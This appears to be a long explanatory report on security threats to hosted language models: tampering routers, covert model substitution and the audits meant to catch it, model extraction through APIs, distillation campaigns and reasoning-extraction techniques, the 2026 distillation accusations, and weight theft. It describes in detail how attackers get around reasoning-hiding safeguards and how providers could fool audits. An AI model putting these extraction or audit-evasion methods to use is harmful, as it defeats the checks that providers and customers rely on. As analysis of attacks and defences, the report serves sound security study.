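The agent's software can refuse risky commands. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that allowed downloads only from approved websites and only of approved packages. It blocked all 1,000 attacks in the test set and 1% of harmless commands. But an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time, for example by placing the malicious file on an approved website. A program that looked for unusual commands caught 89% of simple substitutions and 50% of swapped packages. It also raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless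 commands, which would be about 20 a day for an agent that ran 300 commands a day.

Neither defence can check whether the command matches what the model wrote. That would require the provider to sign its replies digitally, as mail servers sign email, so that the agent could reject any reply altered on the way. The researchers knew of no major provider that signs tool calls. Signing also wouldn't protect passwords in the request, because the router reads them before the request reaches the provider.

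Xie and colleagues built a router that decrypts traffic only inside an enclave, a protected part of the processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. Before sending a request, the customer's software checks a signed hash of the program in the enclave. All four kinds of attack they tried, including password theft, worked on an ordinary router and failed on this one. The protected router added about six milliseconds to each request. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages. The customer also has to trust the chip maker and the 851 lines of code that handle the traffic.

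### A cheaper model under the same name

A provider or reseller can also replace the whole model with a smaller or more heavily compressed one that costs less to run. The customer sees only the output text, so it may not notice. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a provider may also do this just to spread the load at busy times, but the customer still doesn't get the model it paid for.

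In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to commercial models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 of these services used in 187 research papers. They then tested eight models on each of three services with LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. On two services, the model advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

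In a controlled test, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, 24 honest services would produce less than one false alarm on average, so chance can't explain the 11 that were flagged. But in four of the 11, the closest match was a newer or larger relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to save money has little reason to make that swap, so LLMmap may have confused similar models.

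A correct match doesn't guarantee good performance either. LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, but the model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 83.8% through Google's own API. The researchers could not establish the cause.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways with a similar method in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. Their classifier recognised 97% of replies from OpenAI's own API as GPT-5. Across the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, it recognised between 13% and 97% of replies as GPT-5. Most of the ten charged the right price for GPT-4o, but one charged 62.8% more than its published rates implied.

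Both studies used the developer's API as the reference, so they could detect substitution by a reseller but not by a developer that serves a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

### How a statistical test finds a substitute

If the advertised model is open-weight, an auditor can run the real one and compare. One method, model equality testing, collects replies a from the real model and replies b from the API, and computes

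MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

where E means an average over pairs of replies to the same prompt, and k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If the API runs the real model, replies from different sources agree as often as replies from the same source, and the result is close to zero. In the controlled test by Zhang and colleagues, this method wrongly flagged 4.7% of honest services and missed 18.7% of substitutions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes ranking each API reply among replies that the auditor generates with the real model. If the service is honest, every rank should be equally common.

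Honest providers make both tests harder because they run the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens), discourage repetition or add their own system message. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for this. For each reply, it computes

z = Σ(s(t) − H(t)) / √Σσ²(t)

where s(t) is −log p for the token at position t, according to the real model. H(t) is the value to expect if the real model had chosen the token, and σ²(t) is the variance of that value. An honest reply should have a z near zero. The test finds the temperature at which the z scores of the whole batch come closest to balancing out, then counts the replies that still score above 3. For long replies from one model, it raises an alarm if there are more than five such replies in 200.

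The test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services in at most 6.9% of audits, and 200 requests cost less than $0.16. The table shows how often the test caught a service that secretly answered 10% of 200 requests with something other than the advertised Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Replies up to 30 tokens | Replies up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
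| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from an independent provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

Substitution is harder to detect when the two models are closely related. When the substitute was the previous release, served from the developer's own platform, the test caught at most 7% of cases with long replies, even when a quarter of 400 requests were substituted. It also nearly always passed services that had compressed the model to 4 bits, at least on short replies. After Mei and colleagues adjusted the two older tests to accept the same range of honest settings, neither caught any case in which 10% of 200 short requests were substituted.

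### How a provider can pass an audit

One of the simplest ways to cheat is to serve a compressed version of the model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the replies of four models from those of their compressed versions, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Asking the model for its name doesn't help, because a compressed model gives the same name as the original, and a hidden system message can make a different model give a false name.

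A provider can also substitute another model for only some requests. In the same research, model equality testing became useless once the share of replies from a compressed model fell to 20%. But substituting less often also limits the provider's profit. If the substitute costs a fifth as much to run, using it for 5% of requests cuts running costs by only 4%.

A provider can profit more by recognising the audit. If it spots well-known test questions, it can send them to the real model and everything else to the cheaper one. The test by Mei and colleagues uses ordinary conversations, which are harder to spot, but a provider could still give every new customer the real model for the first few hundred requests. To catch this, an auditor would have to spread the test over time and use established accounts.

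Some providers also withhold token probabilities. These are better evidence than text of whether a model has been changed, because even small changes to the weights affect them. An auditor who has the probabilities still needs the real model to compare them with.

### Proving which model produced a reply

With the provider's cooperation, a customer can check individual replies. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, do this by removing most of the randomness from the choice of tokens. Common software picks the token i with the highest value of

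logit(i) + T × g(i)

where T is the temperature and g(i) is a random number that the software generates from a starting value called the seed. A customer who knows the seed and has the weights can repeat the calculation and see whether the same tokens come out.

The outputs won't always match, because different processors round numbers differently. In one experiment the researchers cite, the same request produced 80 different replies in 1,000 runs, even with random choice switched off. But when both sides used the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched. The remaining differences were small enough that the method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The payroll firm could check a hosted copy of Mellum 2 this way, but not a closed model.

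Enclaves can also hold a whole model and its software, and some recent graphics processors support enclaves. The hardware then signs a statement identifying the program and weights it loaded. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way, it handled about 3% fewer tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests. This approach requires the provider to offer the service and the customer to trust the chip maker.

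A zero-knowledge proof requires no trusted hardware, and the verifier doesn't need the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves mathematically that those weights produced the reply. But generating the proof is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights, or more than 18 days for a 2,000-token reply.

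Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reduces the cost by proving only a random sample of the calculation. If a share σ of it is wrong, k samples find an error with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k

With σ = 50% and k = 105, a cheating provider escapes detection with probability 2^−105. Even with 2^64 attempts, its chance of succeeding is at most 2^−41, or less than one in a trillion. But the system accepts a reply if the provider falsifies slightly less than half of the calculation, because that is within the permitted limit. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as swapping the whole model, makes nearly all of the calculation wrong. Lowering the limit to 10% would make the proof require about 6.6 times as much computation. Even in a less demanding mode, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

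Other schemes need much less computation. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) attach a tag to the calculation, and the tag no longer matches if someone tampers with the calculation. This added less than 1% to the provider's running time on a LLaMA 2 model. The scheme resists the attacks they designed against it, which is weaker evidence than a mathematical proof that covers every attack.

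Even a valid zero-knowledge proof only shows that the reply came from the weights the provider committed to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows how a provider can exploit this by committing to weights that make the model need very little computation. The proof is then correct, although the provider never ran the model the customer expected. To rule this out, the developer would have to publish the commitment for the real weights, or an auditor with access to those weights would have to confirm that the provider's commitment matches them.

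## How can a model be copied through its API?

A customer of a hosted model receives its replies but never its weights. The replies can be enough to copy part of the model. One approach is to calculate the weights from the replies, which recovers all the weights of very simple models and of one layer in some language models. The other is distillation, in which someone collects many replies and trains another model to produce similar ones. The copy has different weights but some of the same abilities. The 2026 dispute between American and Chinese AI companies is about distillation.

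### Calculating weights from replies

Suppose a lender offers an API that takes d facts about a borrower, x, and returns the probability p that the borrower will default. If the model is a logistic regression, then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

where w is a list of d weights and b is one more number. Rearranging gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b

Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen queries reveal the whole model. With two inputs, three queries are enough:

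| Input | Probability returned | log(p / (1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 26.9% | −1.0 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 73.1% | 1.0 | first weight = 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 37.8% | −0.5 | second weight = −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5 |

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues described this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They copied a handwritten-digit recognition model from Amazon's prediction service in about 70 seconds, using 650 queries. The model had 64 inputs and ten possible answers, so it had 10 × (64 + 1) = 650 unknown numbers. The attack needs precise probabilities. If the lender's API returned only "approve" or "refuse", an attacker would need many more queries to find the boundary between the two.

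A neural network is much harder to solve because it has many layers with non-linear steps between them. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues showed that an attacker could still recover every weight of one simple kind of network in a feasible time. They tested the hardest step on an image classifier with over a million weights. But the method needs extremely precise outputs and full control of the numerical inputs, and commercial language models don't provide either.

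### What logits reveal about a language model

Before a language model scores the possible next tokens, it condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, h. The number d is called the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives the logits:

z = W h

A model may produce 100,000 logits, but it computes them all from d numbers, where d is the model's width, usually only a few thousand. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses this fact. In a toy model with four tokens and a width of two, the rows of the output matrix W could be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

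| Prompt | h, which the attacker can't see | Logits, which the attacker can see |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| C | (2, 2) | 2, 2, 4, 2 |

The logits for C are exactly 0.8 times those for A plus 0.4 times those for B. The logits for every further prompt will also be a mixture of those for A and B, so the attacker concludes that the width is two. For a real model, the attacker needs somewhat more than d replies. Rounding errors make the pattern inexact, but the number of independent directions in the data is still usually clear.

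The replies also reveal part of W. In the toy model, the third logit is always the sum of the first two. But the attacker can recover the last layer only as WG, where G is an unknown invertible matrix, because (WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh.

At the time, OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of only the top few tokens, but it let customers raise the scores (logits) of tokens they chose. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues could reconstruct the logits of all tokens by raising a few at a time into the top group. For less than $20, they recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that the models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. After they reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make it harder.

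Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that most models rescale h before the last layer, which confines the logits to the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. Knowing the exact ellipse would remove much of the uncertainty about W. The researchers extracted it from small models but consider this infeasible for commercial ones. An ellipse in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknowns, or about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096, and each complete set of logits gives only one equation.

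Knowing a model's width helps a competitor guess its size, but nobody can run a model with only its last layer. These attacks leave nearly all of a large model's weights secret.

### Training a copy on the replies

In distillation, the model that supplies the replies is called the teacher and the model that learns from them is the student. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. If they have the teacher's probabilities, they can train the student to lower

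Σ p_teacher(i) × log[p_teacher(i) / p_student(i)]

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. This is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. A customer who receives only text can instead lower

L = average[−log p_student(t, y | x)]

where x is the question, y is the teacher's answer and t is its reasoning trace, the working it writes before the answer. This is the ordinary loss from pretraining, applied to the teacher's text. If the provider hides t, the student has only y to learn from.

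A final answer doesn't show a student model how to reach it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a student with 1.5 billion weights solved 74.9% of school mathematics problems after training on full reasoning traces, and 6.1% after training on final answers alone. Part of this difference may arise because training on answers alone teaches a model to skip working that it might otherwise have done well.

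Summaries of a model's reasoning are still useful for training a student model, at least when they come from a strong teacher. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports a test by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Students trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, while students trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found exact traces taught coding and defensive security better than summaries did. Both companies have an interest in showing that hidden reasoning is valuable. Their comparisons measure the advantage of full traces over summaries, not the total gain from distillation.

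A tool-use record contains the commands an agent issued and their results. A student model can learn from these when to run a test, how to read an error message and what to try next. These lessons matter for agents, and a mathematics trace contains few of them.

A student model can also learn from a teacher model that grades its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The student then learns from its own attempts and doesn't have to imitate the teacher's text.

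### Rebuilding reasoning that the provider hides

Most providers of reasoning models return only an answer and a short summary of the reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested whether an attacker could fill in the rest. Their method has three steps:

1. Take an open model that shows its full reasoning, shorten its traces into summaries, and train a second model to reconstruct a full trace from the question, summary and answer.
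2. Send questions to the target model, and have the second model write a plausible trace for each reply.
3. Train the student on the invented traces and the target's real answers.

The target was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and 10,000 queries to it cost $173. The open model was DeepSeek's R1. The table shows the accuracy of two student models, which had 7 and 8 billion weights, on competition mathematics (MATH500) and an Indian engineering entrance exam (JEEBench).

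| Training data | Qwen, maths | Qwen, exam | Llama, maths | Llama, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| Target's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| Target's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 16.4% | 5.5% |
| Target's answers and invented traces | 76.0% | 43.7% | 52.4% | 19.9% |
| R1's own answers and traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |

Both students got worse after copying the visible replies but improved with the invented traces. They still scored far below GPT-5.4 mini, which got 91.4% and 85.1% on the two tests. Qwen closed only about a quarter of the gap on each test, and its score on a coding benchmark didn't change.

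Anyone can use R1's traces without querying a closed model, and training on them improved the Llama student more than the attack did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that R1 is about as strong as their target, and expect the attack to be more useful against a target much stronger than any open model. When they used a weak open model in place of R1, Qwen scored 31.6% on the exam, a small gain over its original 28.3%. Increasing the number of queries to 15,000 also helped, and Qwen reached 80.8% in mathematics, though only 44.5% on the exam.

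These experiments used small student models and no more than 25,000 queries. A large laboratory can use millions of replies and a much better student model, so the results are probably a poor guide to how much it could gain at most.

### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to TechInformed. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models. The laboratories allegedly bought access from resellers. Such services can also put their ordinary customers at risk.

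Anthropic identified the laboratories from IP addresses, payment methods and other information attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, this information matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Anthropic published much higher figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

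| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
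| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure; accused of secretly owning a reseller |
| SenseTime | not named | no figure; accused of buying other people's transcripts |

The figures don't rank the laboratories reliably, because they cover different periods and count very different kinds of exchanges. Alibaba allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning by adding an instruction to each request, then trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on the results. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up traces it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Anthropic found that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but Moonshot may not have trained its models on the rest.

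Claude's reasoning was hidden, but Claude returned a coded reference to it so that a customer's software could continue the conversation later. Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into text.

OpenAI described a similar campaign on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It said that, starting in the first week of July, the operators had manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning, without breaking its encryption or entering a database. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI attributed the campaign to Moonshot.

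In a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) published on 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI had already accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their list included StepFun, which Anthropic hadn't named, but not Xiaomi or SenseTime. The agencies went further than Anthropic by calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

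### Errors in the advisory

The agencies' account of DeepSeek can't be right as written. They list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out later:

| Model on the agencies' list | First release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
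| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and 2.5 Flash Preview | spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May 2025, and it released further models in the V3 series later that year. This could explain some of the entries, but not GPT-5, Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5, which didn't exist by the middle of 2025 and so couldn't have helped to train even the May version of R1. Perhaps the agencies combined several years of evidence about DeepSeek under the names of its two best-known models.

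Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a licence that lets anyone build on them, so distilling it is hardly evidence of a malicious campaign.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. But DeepSeek explained in its V3 report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. People who quoted it as the full cost of developing the model were wrong whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

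These mistakes are a good reason to distrust the advisory on the origins of R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. They don't clear DeepSeek, because Anthropic's evidence concerns later traffic to its own servers and doesn't depend on the agencies' list.

### How much Chinese progress comes from distillation?

The accusations offer much more evidence of the number of exchanges than of what those exchanges contributed. NSA, CISA and FBI use the scale and sophistication of the campaigns to infer that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. But a laboratory could make millions of requests and gain little, or gain a lot from a few thousand good ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured distillation's share of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really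 matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the performance benefit as the central question in the dispute.

The reported volumes are large enough to matter in post-training. OpenThoughts3, a large public collection, has 1.2 million reasoning examples, and Anthropic attributed about 125 times as many exchanges to Alibaba in three months. The February report attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, slightly more than the 114,000 examples in an earlier version of that collection. Those exchanges could hardly be the main source of the abilities of DeepSeek's models.

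DeepSeek's R1 paper also provides evidence that a laboratory can produce strong reasoning without training on another model's reasoning traces. It describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Other researchers have since used similar methods successfully. These results don't rule out distillation elsewhere in DeepSeek's training, and the web text used to train any recent model contains some output from other models.

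The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the replies from American models, which only the accused laboratories could do. On the available evidence, distillation probably saved several of them time and money in post-training, especially for coding and agents. The claim that it is the core of Chinese AI development remains unproven. Chinese laboratories still had to run their models efficiently and pretrain capable ones, because a student model trained from a weak base model stays well behind its teacher.

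### The case against the accusers

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, argues that distillation is a standard industry technique and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" and protect its monopoly. Tian spoke in June, before Anthropic accused SenseTime too.

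The point about the technique is correct, and Anthropic agrees with it. It objects to the fake accounts, stolen payment cards and lack of permission. Open research has also relied on other companies' models. Interconnects notes that prominent early work on reasoning built on Google's Gemini.

Critics also see a double standard. Fortune (2026) discussed the February accusation alongside Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement makes Anthropic's complaint look inconsistent, but it doesn't affect whether the fake accounts existed.

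Anthropic has a political interest in overstating distillation's importance. In February, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. It reasoned that Chinese progress depends in large part on American models, and so doesn't show that the restrictions don't work. This argument is stronger if Chinese laboratories achieved less on their own. Anthropic also competes for customers with the companies it accuses.

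Anthropic is also concerned about safety, because a student model can learn its teacher's abilities without its refusals, and many Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. This concern is plausible, although a model trained without copying another could pose the same risk if its developer does little safety work.

Outsiders can't check the evidence behind the attributions, because it consists of private account records. Two competing companies agree on Moonshot's methods, which makes the accusation against it more credible. Government agencies' support adds less, because the agencies may have relied on the companies' records.

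### Which defences work, and who pays for them?

Providers look for accounts that behave alike, share payment methods or send huge numbers of similar requests. An innocent-looking request, such as one for a careful data analysis, becomes suspicious when hundreds of linked accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. Bans alone are a weak remedy because the copier can switch to other accounts, as Alibaba quickly did when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 that it was using. Anthropic now tries to link accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. It can also demand proof of identity, though this takes some privacy from honest users. A laboratory can avoid these account checks by buying transcripts from a reseller.

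Hiding the reasoning makes each stolen reply less useful. Since 31 August 2026, new API accounts can't edit the messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation, because Anthropic says such edits could make Claude reveal that reasoning. A separate classifier blocks requests that try to extract reasoning. Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that these measures had reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. This early estimate comes from the company's own monitoring, which can't count extraction it doesn't detect.

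OpenAI published its defences on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In OpenAI's internal test, according to O'Shei, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also checks whether the instructions its models send to tools contain reasoning.

These measures protect the exact traces, which are the best training material. They can't stop someone from collecting answers and inventing traces to match, as Zhang and colleagues did, although the gains in that experiment were modest.

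These defences also cause problems for honest customers. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, and that the company has charged for blocked requests since 24 September. If the payroll firm's assistant sent 10,000 requests a day, up to ten could be wrongly blocked, and the firm would still pay for them. Some developers also had to rewrite software that edited earlier messages for legitimate reasons. O’Shei objects that users pay for reasoning they can't read and lose an early warning when an agent goes wrong. That loss is serious for a firm whose agents can change its files, because a summary may leave out the step that would have alarmed a programmer.

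Altering replies without telling the user is more hazardous, because a provider will sometimes suspect the wrong customer of distillation, and that customer then pays for worse answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI nonetheless recommend subtly altering replies to suspected distillers. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, rewritten traces cut the same small student's score on school mathematics from 74.9% to 13.6%. Discarding the traces didn't help the distiller, because the student learned even less from final answers alone.

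Anthropic had already tried silent changes for a related purpose. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June, hidden safeguards weakened the model's help with developing advanced language models. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objected that the line between this work and other AI research, including safety research, is very blurred, and that classifiers often flag innocent requests. Researchers also feared that hidden changes would distort their evaluations of the model. Anthropic apologised within days and made the safeguards visible. WinBuzzer (2026) described the hidden safeguards as a defence against distillation, but Anthropic says in the text Willison quotes that its measures against distillation were visible from the start.

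When a model refuses visibly, an honest customer can complain or use another model, but a distiller can also see which requests fail. One laboratory tried more than 12,000 extraction techniques on Claude, one per request, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic now sets tighter limits on accounts that keep trying, which makes such searches harder.

A company that defends its own models well may only drive distillers to a competitor. Anthropic saw Zhipu's staff give up on copying Fable's cybersecurity abilities and switch to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Providers would make such a switch harder by sharing information about distillers' accounts and methods. But distillers are also paying customers, and a provider that does nothing can keep their money. Anthropic says it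 has turned away meaningful revenue, amounting to trillions of tokens of traffic.

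## How are model weights stolen?

Someone who copies the weight files gets the whole model, whereas distillation reproduces some of its abilities at best. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that the thief then needs only the model's structure, which the weights may reveal, and computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

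Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the provider's fees, usage limits, monitoring or bans, and can fine-tune it until it stops refusing harmful requests. The thief also has white-box access, so they can calculate adversarial inputs that are likely to work on the provider's copy, which has the same weights.

### Ways to reach the files

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, grouped into nine categories. Most are ordinary espionage or hacking, and RAND found real examples of the great majority of the 38.

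Nearly all the experts worried about insiders. An outsider can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an agent hired. Some experts thought that, to be safe, a laboratory had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

An outsider with an employee's password can do much of what the employee can. Attackers get passwords by trickery, by guessing, or from a badly protected computer. In the breach of LastPass, the password manager company, attackers started with an employee's home computer, whose media software lacked a fix released more than two years earlier. Spare copies of the weights make theft easier. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers at AI laboratories sometimes still keep weights on their laptops.

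Attackers can also steal weights from the developer's partners, such as a cloud company that hosts the model, a large customer that runs it on its own machines, or an outside tester who has a copy. The security of the weights then depends on whichever holder protects them least.

An attacker can also break into the servers that run the model. Encrypting the files on disk doesn't help much, because an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. An intruder with full control of the machine can then read them. The GPU attacks on memory are one way to get that control.

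Physical access lets attackers get around most network defences. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider remote control of the computer it is plugged into. A terabyte fits on a memory card smaller than a postage stamp, so limits on network traffic don't stop someone who can plug one in.

Side channels are physical traces of a computation, such as a chip's power use, timing or radio emissions. These vary slightly with the numbers the chip is processing, so an attacker who measures them many times can sometimes work out a secret. Recovering a trillion weights this way would be extremely slow, so a more practical target is probably the short key that decrypts the weight file. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible such attacks are.

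### Five security levels

RAND defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
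| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from every outside network, eight independent layers |

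RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment didn't exist. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a detailed standard for that level, appeared in May 2026.

The leading laboratories are well short of it. On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

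Anthropic's own statements support the two anonymous sources and the outside assessment, which would be weak evidence alone. *Activating ASL-3 protections* described the security measures Anthropic added in May 2025 as suitable against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and isn't the same as RAND's SL3. According to Faisal, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its safeguards, along with state hackers who combine previously unknown software flaws. SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so a rating at or just below it is plausible. Anthropic also said that no leading developer, itself included, had good enough security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4.

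### What people have actually taken

News reports often describe different kinds of loss as the theft of an AI model. In 2024, RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of a leading model had leaked permanently. The first was Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Meta had given the weights to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week. The second was a Mistral model that an employee of one of the French company's early customers leaked in January 2024. In both cases the developer had handed over a copy, so nobody needed to break in.

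In the best-known conviction, a federal jury in San Francisco found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The stolen files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its AI supercomputers, but did not include any model weights.

Knowledge of how to design a model can be worth as much as a model, because it helps a rival build the next one. It is also harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is scattered across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

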